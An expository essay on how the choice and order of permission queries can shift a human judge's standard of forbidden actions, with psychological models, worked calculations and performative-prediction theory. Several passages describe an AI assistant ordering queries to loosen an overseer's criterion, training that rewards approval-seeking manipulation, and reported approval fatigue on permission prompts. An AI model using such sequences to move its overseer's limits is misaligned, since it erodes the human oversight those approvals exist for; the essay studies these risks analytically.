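# How the choice and order of questions can shift a judge's standard of forbidden behaviour

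## Learning a prohibition from a judge whose standard is still forming

Some prohibitions depend so much on circumstances that nobody can write them down in full beforehand. One alternative is to have a machine learn the rule from cases. The machine describes actions, a person answers "allowed" or "forbidden" to each, and after enough answers the machine infers a rule that it can apply to other actions. This method assumes that the person already has a standard when the questioning starts and that the answers reflect it. Psychologists who study judgement have been collecting evidence against that assumption for half a century. People often seem to form a standard while they answer, and if they do, the choice and order of the questions may help determine that standard.

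A small company might give an AI assistant access to its shared files. The assistant can rename drafts, merge folders, delete old versions and email documents to clients. Some of these actions would be disastrous, so it asks the office manager whether it may delete duplicate invoices or move signed contracts. Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, worked in roughly this way for a long time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that, by default, it asked for approval before running commands or modifying files.

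The manager is the *judge*, the person whose answers define what counts as forbidden (learning theory calls this role the oracle). The assistant is the *learner*, and each case it puts to her is a *query*. We can place the cases on a line of increasing severity, from renaming a draft to emailing the payroll to a stranger. The judge's *criterion* is the point on the line above which she says "forbidden", and the learner's job is to find it. Real prohibitions have more than one dimension, since an action can be harmless to confidentiality and still impossible to undo, but a single line is enough to show most of what can go wrong.

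A learner could work through a list of queries that its designer fixed in advance. An *adaptive learner* instead chooses each query based on earlier answers, so that it needs fewer of them. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 100 and the criterion could be anywhere in that range. The adaptive learner first asks about a case at 50. If the answer is "allowed", it asks about 75, and if "forbidden", about 25. It keeps halving the remaining range in this way, and after seven queries the range is 100/2⁷, or about 0.8 of a point. A fixed list needs 127 evenly spaced queries to guarantee the same precision, which would take more of the manager's time.

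Even a few answers from a person can make predictions of their later decisions much more accurate. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected decisions about data sharing from 205 people and built a model to predict each person's further decisions. The model was right 66.9% of the time without any of the person's own answers, and one to four answers improved its accuracy by 10.8%. Other designs save the judge's time by asking only about doubtful cases. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), for example, describes an agent that carries out clearly safe actions, refuses harmful ones and refers uncertain ones to the user.

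Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's verdicts about its behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) found that most RLHF methods for selecting queries also score each candidate by some measure of the learner's uncertainty. These methods often beat random selection, though not always. One popular measure favours the queries that are hardest for the human to answer, which in the manager's case lie close to her criterion. If her standard is only half formed, an efficient learner will ask mostly about cases on which she has least to report.

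Tests of adaptive learners mostly miss shifts in the judge's standard, because simulated people answer the questions. In *GUIDE*, Tiwari (2026) shows that an adaptive system makes better investment recommendations after a few exchanges, but the investors are simulated. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) also uses simulated users and warns that real ones have inconsistent or evolving preferences, which its evaluation does not test.

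### Preferences built during the asking

The best-known statement of the opposing view is the psychologist Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995), which argues that people often construct a preference as they answer, using whatever the question makes prominent. Slovic borrows a story about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thought the evidence on human values fitted the third umpire best.

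Much of that evidence concerns *preference reversals*, which Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), demonstrated in three experiments. The pair later took the experiment to a Las Vegas casino, where they offered gamblers bets like these:

- The P bet has 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24.
- The $ bet has 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5.

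Both bets yield 9 chips on average: (11 × 12 − 1 × 24)/12 for the P bet and (2 × 79 − 10 × 5)/12 for the $ bet. When the gamblers were asked to choose between them, they split about evenly. When they were asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the $ bet higher about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the P bet, 87% priced the $ bet higher.

A person with a stored ranking of the two bets should give the same ranking whether pricing them or choosing between them. Slovic explains the discrepancy by saying that people focus on different features of the bets depending on the question. Someone setting a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts downwards, usually not far enough, while someone choosing gives more weight to the chance of winning. Neither answer is obviously the person's true ranking.

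In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments that they openly designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They used special incentives and controlled for order, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, so reversals are not a fixed feature of the mind. But the office manager's conditions are much more like those of the early experiments, because she gets plenty of repetition, little feedback, and no penalty for contradicting herself.

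Slovic also reports a road-safety problem that is somewhat closer to prohibitions than bets are, since it asks people to weigh lives against money. When respondents chose between two programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. The two methods gave these different results even though most people would say they hold firm values about saving lives.

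These experiments, though, vary the *form* of the question. They undermine the idea of a single stored ranking, but whether the order of a series of allowed-or-forbidden queries can move a criterion needs separate evidence. Not every standard looks constructed, either. Wu and colleagues found that people's decisions about sharing data tended to stay consistent within a given context. An office manager who has handled payroll for ten years probably has a settled view about payroll.

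### Settling, and where it ends up

Few researchers believe that people build every preference from scratch each time. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) argue that people construct preferences when a domain is new to them, and that experience then stabilises those preferences. In one of their studies, 39 students made twelve choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rated all the ovens. A choice counted as a violation if the student later rated another oven in the set more highly. Violations fell from 60% of choices in the first half to 49% in the second, while the students became faster and more confident about how much each attribute mattered.

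The preferences did settle, but from a poor start and not very far. Picking at random from three ovens would produce violations about two-thirds of the time, so the early choices were barely better than chance, and the later ones still contradicted the final ratings almost half the time. Hoeffler and Ariely also scored each choice against ratings that the students gave at the end, so violations would fall whether the students were discovering a preference they had held all along or their choices were changing what they preferred. Hoeffler and Ariely recognise both processes. They compare the second to acquiring a taste for bitter beer, and they take their own studies to show the first. But we can't tell from the violation rate alone which one occurred, so when a judge becomes consistent under questioning, the questions may have led her to her standard.

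Another of their studies used unpleasant noises, chosen because nobody has prior preferences about them. Some students practised on easy choices, where one option was plainly worse, and others on hard choices with real trade-offs. The easy-choice group was more confident in the 45 choices that followed. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that the hard choices had produced steadier preferences. However, the total number of violations did not differ significantly between the groups, so the result about confidence is firmer. It seems that easy queries can make a judge confident in a standard she has not worked out.

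### Four explanations for a changed answer

Suppose the assistant asks the manager in its fifth query whether it may delete the draft of a three-year-old contract, and she forbids it. It asks about the same case again in its fortieth query, and she allows it. At least four things could explain the different answers.

She may simply have been inconsistent. The case lies near her criterion and she could have gone either way on both occasions. Random inconsistency has no direction, so over many repetitions the errors tend to cancel and the learner can average them out. (In the extreme case she has no view at all and answers because someone asked, a possibility that Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, include in a wider taxonomy of responses.)

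Or she may feel exactly as she did about deleting the draft but be using the word "forbidden" differently. At first it meant "ask me before you do it", and by the fortieth query she is saving it for things the assistant must never do. Health researchers, who ask patients to rate their own condition over months or years, know this problem as part of *response shift*. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier et al., 2021) traces the term to a 1979 study of a programme meant to reduce dogmatism. Participants rated themselves as *more* dogmatic afterwards, yet in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. The researchers suspected that the participants' internal standard for dogmatism had changed between the two ratings.

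Answers can also lose their usual meaning when the judge stops paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tired testers had probably stopped reading the prompts, so their approvals no longer expressed a judgment and are not evidence that they had come to forbid only more severe actions. The experiment also cannot show any one person changing, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the early and late rates therefore come from different people.

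The manager's standard may have changed. She understands the case as she did before and means the same thing by "forbidden", but she now thinks that deleting old drafts is acceptable. A systematic change of this kind during questioning is *drift*. People who grade the outputs of AI models show something similar, called criteria drift. In the health literature, *recalibration* means a change in the yardstick, like the one in the dogmatism study. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (2023) separates it from *reprioritization*, a change in how much each component matters, and *reconceptualization*, a change in what the thing is. The manager would be reprioritizing if she came to care more about tidy folders than about complete records, and reconceptualizing if she decided that a draft was never a record.

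Finally, she may have learned between the two queries that the company keeps nightly backups. Her standard would then have been "nothing we can't get back" all along, and only her belief about deletion would have changed. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, studied this kind of change with 25 people shopping for a sweater with an imagined AI agent. Every participant had at least one feature on which they needed examples or an explanation before stating a preference. Participants went on to state a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples and 75% of those where they asked for explanations. The study models the shopper as learning which features matter while the target item stays fixed, so it doesn't cover a shopper whose target changes.

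The four kinds of reversal need different responses. Noise calls for averaging, a shifted yardstick calls for clearer wording, and a verdict based on new knowledge should replace the old one. A changed standard is harder to handle, because it is not obvious whether the manager's earlier or later standard should count. Yet in all four cases the learner gets the same data, a "forbidden" followed by an "allowed".

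### How a learner can cause the shift

The most familiar worry is deliberate influence. A vendor who wants broad permissions for its assistant could have it ask first about emailing the payroll, hoping that deleting a few drafts will then seem trivial. The machine itself need not intend the influence. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers added simple automated agents to a network of people. The agents encouraged selected pairs to cooperate, and cooperation in the network rose. Deliberate influence is not always suspect. Kanwal and Tran point out that moral education and public health set out to shape what people want, and Slovic quotes a proposal that surveyors of environmental values should work as "architects" of a defensible judgement, since there may be no existing judgement to uncover.

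Influence can also arise as a side effect of what the designers optimise the learner for. If they reward the assistant for finishing tasks with few refusals, training will favour whatever orders of queries lead to approval, including any that work by shifting the manager's criterion, even if nobody planned it. Kaufmann and colleagues list a related concern in the debate over RLHF, that a learner may have an incentive to manipulate its human teacher into giving feedback that is easier to optimise. This kind of influence requires a score that improves when the judge's standard shifts, and enough optimisation to find the queries that shift it.

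The remaining route is accident, which needs neither of those things. If order affects verdicts, every order has some effect, including one that nobody chose. An assistant that goes through the shared drive alphabetically will reach "Accounts" before "Templates", so the manager sees the sensitive cases first. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the sequence of queries can matter because people get used to the task, their preferences change as they go, and their effort rises and falls. Suggested answers can also influence people. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants often worked out what they wanted by adopting, editing or reacting against the options that the system proposed.

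With adaptive questioning, two managers with identical half-formed standards may differ by chance on the query at 50. One then gets a case at 75 and the other a case at 25, and their later questions differ too. If the cases a judge has seen affect her later verdicts, the two could end up with different criteria because of that one chance difference. This kind of accidental influence requires no intent or intelligence. Here it comes from a simple halving rule, and a printed form with its questions in an unlucky order could have the same effect.

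## Models of a moving criterion, with worked calculations

How far apart the two managers end up depends on how each case affects later verdicts. Psychologists have several models of this effect, most of them developed for judgements of weights, tones and colours. The models differ on the effect's direction as well as its size, so the same queries can make a judge stricter under one model and more lenient under another. This section applies each model to the same office manager, using illustrative numbers that nobody has fitted to data.

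### Severity as a place among other cases

The psychologist Allen Parducci's *range-frequency theory* treats a judgement of severity as a compromise between two comparisons. The judge compares the case with the mildest and the most severe cases she has in mind, and she also ranks it among all of them. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, gives the equation

J = wR + (1 − w)F

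Here J is the judged severity, from 0 to 1. R is the proportion of the range that lies below the case, F is the case's rank, and w is the weight on the range, also between 0 and 1. For the r-th mildest of n cases, F = (r − 1)/(n − 1), so the mildest case has F = 0 and the most severe has F = 1.

Suppose w is 0.5 and the manager forbids anything with a judged severity above 0.6. The assistant asks her about cases at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The case at 50 is in the middle of both the range and the ranking, so its judged severity is 0.5 and she allows it.

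If the assistant had asked about 10, 20, 30, 50 and 90 instead, the range would be the same, but 50 would now rank fourth of five. R is still 0.5 and F is 0.75, so J is 0.625 and she forbids the case at 50. Suppose the assistant then replaces the case at 90 with one at 150, extending the scale to a case worse than any so far. The case at 50 still ranks fourth, but it is only 40/140 of the way along the range, so J falls to about 0.52 and she allows it again.

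Her cutoff for judged severity stayed at 0.6, but the severity at which a case reached that cutoff changed. Linear interpolation between the scores of neighbouring cases puts this criterion at 58 in the first set, 48 in the second and 67 in the third.

Parducci tested the theory by having people turn over cards to win small sums and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7. Everyone won 14 cents a card on average. One group's sums ranged from 1 to 21 cents, mostly near the top, and the other's ranged from 7 to 27 cents, mostly near the bottom. The average ratings were 4.5 and 3.4, and the theory predicts 4.5 and 3.5 if w is 0.5. Parducci also collected ten published comparisons of ratings, including ratings of the size of squares and the sweetness of drinks. In all ten, people gave a lower rating to an item near the middle of the range when most of the other items were high.

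These are a long way from prohibitions, and so is the subject of the best recent comparison of the rival theories. In *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023) asked people how satisfied they would be with various salaries, given what others earned for the same work. Of six theories, only range-frequency theory fitted all the results. But Birnbaum and Rouvere add that earlier studies of moral judgements found similar effects.

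The weight w matters a good deal for a learner. At w = 0, only rank counts, and the manager forbids roughly the top 40% of whatever she sees, even if all of it is harmless. People can come close to judging by rank alone. *A Theory of Criterion Setting With an Application to Sequential Dependencies* (Treisman and Williams, 1984) describes an experiment in which listeners heard one of two tones on each trial and called it loud or soft, without feedback. When the share of louder tones rose from 10% to 90%, the share of "loud" answers rose only from 52% to 60%. But the tones were hard to tell apart, so the manager may rely less on rank when the cases differ as clearly as a duplicate invoice and a signed contract.

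### A criterion that follows the cases

In these calculations the order of the cases makes no difference, because the manager compares each case with the whole set. To follow her criterion from one query to the next we need a rule for updating it. An older theory, Harry Helson's *adaptation level*, supplies one. Helson proposed that people judge each new stimulus against a weighted average of all the relevant stimuli they have met. We can turn this into a criterion c that moves a fixed fraction a of the way towards each case:

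new c = c + a(x − c)

where x is the severity of the case she has just seen. (Using c as her criterion goes a little beyond Helson, whose adaptation level is the point at which a stimulus seems average. A judge might well draw the line for "forbidden" somewhere else.)

Let c start at 60 and a be 0.1. A query at 90 moves c by a tenth of the 30-point gap, to 63. A second query at 90 moves it by 2.7 points, and each later one closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After ten queries c is 90 − 30 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 79.5. Ten queries at 10 would instead move c from 60 to 10 + 50 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 27. The result is a contrast effect, in which a case at 70 becomes acceptable after the severe queries and a case at 30 becomes forbidden after the mild ones.

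The halving strategy does very little harm here. Its first five queries, at 50, 75, 62.5, 56.25 and 59.375, move c to 59, 60.6, 60.8, 60.3 and 60.2 in turn. The queries fall on both sides of the criterion and get closer to it, so their effects are small and mostly cancel out.

A learner that wanted to raise the criterion could keep asking about a case 5 points above the current value of c. Each query raises c by half a point, so forty queries take it from 60 to 80. The manager refuses all forty, and anyone reading the log would see a consistently strict judge, even though her criterion had risen by a third. A learner that was only trying to locate the criterion would start asking about lower-scoring cases after a few refusals, so this sequence is unlikely to occur by accident.

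There is good evidence for an updating rule of this form, though it comes from judgments of vibrations, not of behaviour. *Dynamics of history-dependent perceptual judgment* (Hachen, Reinartz and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which six rats learned to classify vibrations of their whiskers as strong or weak. After a strong vibration the rats were more likely to call the next one weak, as were eight people who judged vibrations on a fingertip. In the rats, the effect of a single vibration was detectable about six trials later. A model in which the criterion moves a fixed fraction towards each vibration predicted the rats' choices better than one with a fixed criterion. The overall gain was small, from 0.83 to 0.84 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but for vibrations just below the boundary it was larger, from 0.52 to 0.58. This makes sense, because a small movement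 of the criterion can only change verdicts on cases close to it, which are also the cases an efficient learner asks about.

The simple rule leaves out the judge's past experience, which Helson's average includes. Birnbaum and Rouvere cite a study that asked people of different ages at what age an adult is neither young nor old. Children of about 10 said 36, college students said 41 and people in their seventies said 49. A manager with ten years of payroll experience presumably remembers so many cases that a few new ones have little effect on her average.

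One way to represent this is to add a pull back towards a home value. If the home value is 60 and the pull is as strong as that of the new cases, endless queries at 90 move c only to 75, where the two pulls balance. Without the pull towards home, c would approach 90. This pull would be strong for a judge with settled views and might be almost absent for one whose standard is still forming.

Birnbaum and Rouvere's results count against adaptation level as a full theory, because an average cannot capture the effects of rank that they found. Adaptation level is still useful for rough calculations of order effects. Like range-frequency theory, it predicts that severe cases generally make other cases look milder.

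### A criterion built from precedents

Judges may also want to be consistent with their earlier decisions. If the manager has just let the assistant delete a two-year-old draft, it seems arbitrary to refuse a slightly newer one. In a simple *precedent model*, she allows any case up to 60, and also any case within 4 points of the last case she allowed. A direct query at 90 fails both tests, so she refuses it. But if the assistant asks about 60, then 63, then 66, she allows each case because it is close to the one before, and after ten steps of 3 she allows 90. If the assistant went up from 60 in steps of 5, she would refuse the first step, at 65.

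Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, offer some support for this kind of process. They conclude from three experiments that slippery slope arguments depend on people's readiness to redraw the boundary of a category. Once people put one item into the category, they become more likely to include similar ones.

The memory-and-contrast model, from the psychology of perception, is similar to the precedent model. *Sequence Effects in the Categorization of Tones Varying in Frequency* (Stewart and Brown, 2004) sets it out and extends it. In this model, people don't remember absolute magnitudes for long. They compare each tone with the one before, repeat the previous label if the two are similar, and switch if they are far apart. When the direction of the difference does not determine the label, the original version gives the probability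 of repeating the previous one as e^(−kd²), where d is the difference and k is a constant.

If we set k at 0.002, a manager who has just allowed a case at 60 has a 98% chance of allowing one at 63 and a 17% chance of allowing one at 90. The chance that she allows all ten steps from 60 to 90 is about 84%. The same arithmetic works in reverse. If she has just refused a case at 90 and the assistant works downwards in steps of 3, there is an 84% chance that she refuses everything down to 60. In the simple precedent model only approvals count, so small steps can loosen her standard but never tighten it. If refusals are precedents too, the direction of travel matters. (In Stewart and Brown's task, people learned the correct label after each tone. Nobody tells the manager the correct verdict, so her own last answer would have to do that job.)

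The table compares the simple precedent model with adaptation level. In each row, a is still 0.1 and the manager starts with a criterion of 60.

| Queries | Criterion afterwards under adaptation level | Criterion afterwards under the precedent model |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at 90 | 79.5 | 60 |
| Ten at 10 | 27 | 60 |
| From 60 to 90 in steps of 3 | 72 | 94 |
| Forty, each 5 above the current criterion | 80 | 60 |
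| Twenty, each 2 below the current criterion | 56 | 100 |

Under the adaptation-level model, starting immediately with extreme queries loosens the manager's standard fastest. Ten queries at 90 raise her criterion more than a gradual climb to 90 does, even if she refuses all ten. Under the precedent model, only approvals move the criterion, so the gradual climb raises it and ten refused queries at 90 do not. Experimenters have compared gradual and abrupt changes by asking people to approve estimates of the money in a jar of pennies.

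A weakness of the precedent model is that it counts only the last approval, so a single query about renaming a file would bring the manager's criterion back from 94 to 60. Real precedents probably last longer, but if they fade at all, a learner could undo some accidental loosening by mixing in easy cases.

### Approvals that tighten and approvals that loosen

The models disagree most clearly in the last row of the table, where the manager approves all twenty cases. Under adaptation level, each case is 2 points milder than her criterion and pulls it down by 0.2, so twenty cases lower it from 60 to 56. Under the precedent model, each approval extends her permission to 4 points above the approved case, which is 2 points above the old criterion. Twenty approvals therefore raise the criterion from 60 to 100, where nothing on the scale is forbidden. A learner's designer who knew only that the manager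 had approved twenty cases just inside her limit could not tell whether she had become stricter or stopped forbidding anything.

Laboratory findings are just as mixed. Treisman and Williams reviewed decades of work on simple sensory judgements and found shifts both toward and away from earlier trials, sometimes in the same data. For instance, when people identify which of two similar stimuli they have met, they tend to repeat their last answer, but their answers also tend to shift away from the last stimulus. Hachen and colleagues saw both effects in people, though in rats the tendency to repeat the last choice was weak or absent.

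So the two models may describe effects that operate together. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, use an equation by the psychologist Robert Wilson with a separate term for each. The probability of a verdict depends on the current case and on sums of past cases and past verdicts, in which recent ones count more. The past cases make the opposite verdict more likely, while the past verdicts make a repeat more likely. Devine and colleagues fitted the equation to the verdicts of 120 people on the colours of dots and the ethics of imaginary research proposals. In the dots task, older adults repeated their previous verdicts more than younger adults did, and their idea of "blue" shifted less. The fitted terms showed no such age difference in the ethics task.

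With some invented weights, an equation like this shows when an approval would tighten the standard and when it would loosen it. Suppose the manager is about to judge a case on which she would otherwise be evenly split. Her log-odds of forbidding it are the natural logarithm of the chance that she forbids it divided by the chance that she allows it. Contrast with a milder previous case adds 0.3 to the log-odds for every 10 points by which that case fell below her criterion, and the tendency to repeat her last answer, "allowed", subtracts 0.5. If the last case was at 58, 2 points below her criterion, contrast adds only 0.06, so her chance of forbidding the new case drops from 50% to 39%. If the last case was at 10, 50 points below, contrast adds 1.5 and her chance of forbidding rises to 73%. The two effects cancel when the approved case is about 17 points below the criterion, so with these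 weights approving a case closer than that loosens the standard, while approving a much milder one tightens it.

### Asking only about doubtful cases

A learner that asks only about doubtful cases stops asking about clear violations. Suppose the assistant began with cases at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and range-frequency theory puts the manager's criterion at 58. The assistant then drops the case at 90. Among the remaining four, a judged severity of 0.6 corresponds to 46, so the case at 50 is now forbidden. If the assistant keeps dropping the most severe case, the criterion falls to 34 and then to 22, at which point the manager would forbid the case at 30, the second mildest on the original list.

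The adaptation-level model predicts a shift in the same direction. If four-fifths of the cases are at 50 and a fifth are clear violations at 100, the average is 60, and the criterion approaches 60 in the long run. Once the violations are removed, the criterion falls toward 50, reaching about 53.5 after ten queries. The precedent model predicts no change, because the manager refused the clear violations and they never served as precedents.

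The psychologist David Levari and colleagues reported this tightening in experiments that made one kind of case rarer. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, explain it with range-frequency theory. They cite later work by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when more extreme examples of the rare category were added to keep ambiguous cases in the same relative position. But Mühlbauer's conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, reports that range-frequency theory and Treisman and Williams's criterion-setting theory can both predict the size of the shift and how it develops over time.

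A judge who tried only to be accurate would forbid less as violations became rare, because an ambiguous case would then be more likely to be innocent. Albrecht and Spektor found this pattern in a small neural network that they trained on a sequence in which one category became rare. When they tested it on an unbalanced set, it correctly classified all the items in the common category but only 61% of those in the rare one. This is a reason for caution about simulated judges, since a simulated manager of this type could drift in the opposite direction to a real one.

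Learners that ask only about doubtful cases also stop asking about clearly harmless ones, and this changes the predictions. Suppose the manager's criterion is 58 and the assistant asks only about cases within 10 points of it, at 48, 53, 58, 63 and 68. If she forgets the earlier cases and judges these against one another, her cutoff of 0.6 falls at 60. Her criterion has risen by 2 points, making her slightly more lenient, because the assistant aims for an even split of verdicts but she forbids only the top 40% of the range. If the assistant then centres its questions on 60, her criterion moves to 62, and it rises by another 2 points each time the assistant recentres. If the assistant also halves the width of its questions each round, the total rise approaches only 4 points. With a cutoff of 0.4, the same process would make her stricter.

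The adaptation-level model predicts no steady movement if the queries are evenly balanced around the criterion, but it also has nothing that returns the criterion to its starting point. If each query falls at random 5 points above or below the current criterion, each one moves the criterion half a point up or down, and after 100 queries it will typically be about 5 points from where it began.

The precedent model is the most troubling here because even the halving strategy gives a wrong answer. The manager allows 50, refuses 75 and 62.5, and allows 56.25 and 59.375. She would now allow 62.5, which she refused two queries earlier, but the assistant has ruled it out and won't ask again. After seven queries, the assistant concludes that her criterion is between 61.7 and 62.5, when it has in fact moved from 60 to 65.7. Under the adaptation-level model, the same strategy gives a range of 60.2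 to 60.9 after seven queries, and the criterion is at 60.3.

If contrast and repetition operate together, asking only about doubtful cases weakens contrast, because no case is far from the line, but repetition remains. The manager's verdicts would then depend more on her own previous verdicts, including any given more or less at random. The earliest ones could matter most. In *Early impressions count* (Zhang, Kemp and Grace, 2026), 27 people sorted numbers into five ordered categories, and the average number in each category was generally similar after 5, 10 and 30 trials. However, the numbers came from the same distribution throughout, and the screen displayed the running averages, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people would keep an early scale if the cases changed.

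A learner's mistaken guess can also become partly true. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* (Aizenman, Goll and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people sorted hues into two groups, such as blue and green. The experimenters moved the range of hues, and the border between the groups moved about half as far, even when they balanced the hues so that people used both answers equally often. People chose about once a second, which is much faster than anyone should decide about signed contracts. But suppose the manager shifted by the same proportion. If her criterion were 60 and the assistant wrongly put it at 70, it would ask about cases from 60 to 80, and her criterion would move to 65. The assistant's error would fall from 10 to 5 because her criterion had moved towards its guess.

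## Learning theory for data that respond to the learner

If a learner's guess can shift the judge's criterion towards it, the learner can become more accurate without learning anything about the judge. Learning theorists call this kind of feedback *performative prediction* and usually study it in large groups of people. A traffic forecast that shows a road as clear sends drivers onto it. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues formalised the subject in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

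Ordinary supervised learning assumes that examples come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a *distribution map* D(θ), where θ is the learner's model and D(θ) is the distribution of data that follows once the learner puts that model to use. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

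Here Z is one example and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for predicting Z badly. Since θ affects both the prediction and the data, a learner can lower its risk by predicting better or by making the data easier to predict.

The learner usually doesn't know the map D, so the common approach is to *retrain*, which means using a model, collecting the resulting data, fitting a new model to them and repeating. If this process settles, it settles on a *performatively stable* model, which fits the data it produces better than any other model does, so retraining returns the same model. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. The two can differ because stability compares models on one fixed set of data, while optimality compares each model on the data it would itself produce.

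### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The *sensitivity* ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The size of a shift is the earth mover's distance, the least total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other. The *strong convexity* γ is the least curvature of the loss. The more sharply the loss curves, the less a small change in the data can move its minimum. The *smoothness* β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model changes.

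When the data shift by one unit, the best-fitting model moves by at most β/γ. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, retraining converges to the same model from every starting point. If any one of the conditions is dropped, retraining can fail to converge. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a loss that is convex but has no curvature, in which retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the model influences the data.

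### A judge who listens to the forecast

Suppose that before each batch of requests the assistant tells the manager what share of them it expects her to forbid. Call this share θ, and suppose that she then forbids a share

q = 0.3 + 0.3θ

The judge forbids 30% of the batch if the assistant announces 0% and 60% if it announces 100%. These figures are invented, but the example is a version of the biased-coin example used by Perdomo and colleagues.

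Under squared loss, the best forecast for a given batch is the share of it that she forbade, so a retraining assistant announces the share from the last batch. Starting from 0, it announces 0.3, 0.39, 0.417 and 0.425, and converges to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.429. The convergence condition holds because squared loss has β = γ = 2, which requires the sensitivity ε to be below 1, and here ε is 0.3.

The performative risk has two parts:

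PR(θ) = (θ − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the error in the forecast. The second is the loss that would remain even if the assistant forecast the share perfectly, because it still couldn't predict which requests she would forbid. Substituting for q gives 0.3 − 0.3θ + 0.4θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.375.

| | Announced share | Share she forbids | Forecast error | Unpredictability | Performative risk |
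|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0 | 0.2449 | 0.2449 |
| Optimal | 0.375 | 0.4125 | 0.0014 | 0.2423 | 0.2438 |

The optimal assistant announces that the judge will forbid 37.5%, although if it knows how she responds to announcements, it can predict that she will forbid 41.25%. The lower announcement still improves its overall accuracy because it moves her away from 50%, where yes-or-no verdicts are hardest to predict. In this example, it reduces the loss by only about half a percent.

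Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, work out the general case. The optimal forecast exaggerates the lead of whichever answer is already more common when people lean towards the forecast, and leans towards 50% when they react against it. Both forecasts keep people's answers further from 50%. In the long-run version of the model, the bias persists however many rounds the learner plays.

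The effect is no longer tiny when the judge is more suggestible. If she forbids a share 0.2 + 0.55θ, retraining still converges, to about 44%, but performative risk is now lowest at θ = 0. If the assistant announces that it expects her to forbid nothing, she forbids 20%, and its loss falls from 0.247 to 0.2. In the model of Tsoy and colleagues, extreme forecasts like this one become optimal once the weight on the forecast reaches one half.

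A similar halfway point appears in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021). Retraining converges for sensitivities up to γ/β, but even with an extra condition on how the data respond, the performative risk is guaranteed to be convex, and so free of false minima, only up to γ/(2β). Above γ/(2β), Miller and colleagues construct a problem in which the only stable model has the *highest* performative risk. They compare stable models to an echo chamber and suggest that learners should model how the data respond and minimise performative risk directly.

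That advice is reasonable for a bank, which cares about its losses on loans, but it seems bad for a learner of prohibitions. The suggestible manager forbids less than half as much under the optimal assistant as under the retraining one, only because this makes her easier to predict. Performative risk counts prediction errors and has no term for changes in her standard.

### A judge with a memory

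In the original framework, a model always produces the same distribution of data, no matter when the learner uses it or which models it used before. The manager's verdict on a query, however, can depend on the queries that came before it. She sees these queries but may never see the assistant's estimate of her criterion. A theory of questioning therefore has to replace models with queries and give the judge a *state* that she carries from one query to the next. In the models of the previous section, this state was her criterion or the last case she had allowed.

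Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, supply the state, though they keep the model as the thing that acts on people. They replace D(θ) with a transition map,

d′ = Tr(d; θ)

in which the new distribution d′ depends on the old one, d, as well as on the model. Stability now belongs to a pair. The model must be the best one for the distribution, and the distribution must stay put while the learner keeps using that model.

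Convergence is harder to guarantee when the data depend on their previous distribution as well as on the model. The condition becomes ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now limits the response to both. For squared loss, this halves the permitted sensitivity, from 1 to 0.5. For example, if a quantity responds to a forecast θ as 1 + 0.6θ, retraining settles at 2.5. If it instead responds as 1 + 0.6d + 0.6θ, where d is its last value, retraining sets θ equal to d. Each round then multiplies the old value by 1.2 and adds 1, so the forecasts grow without limit.

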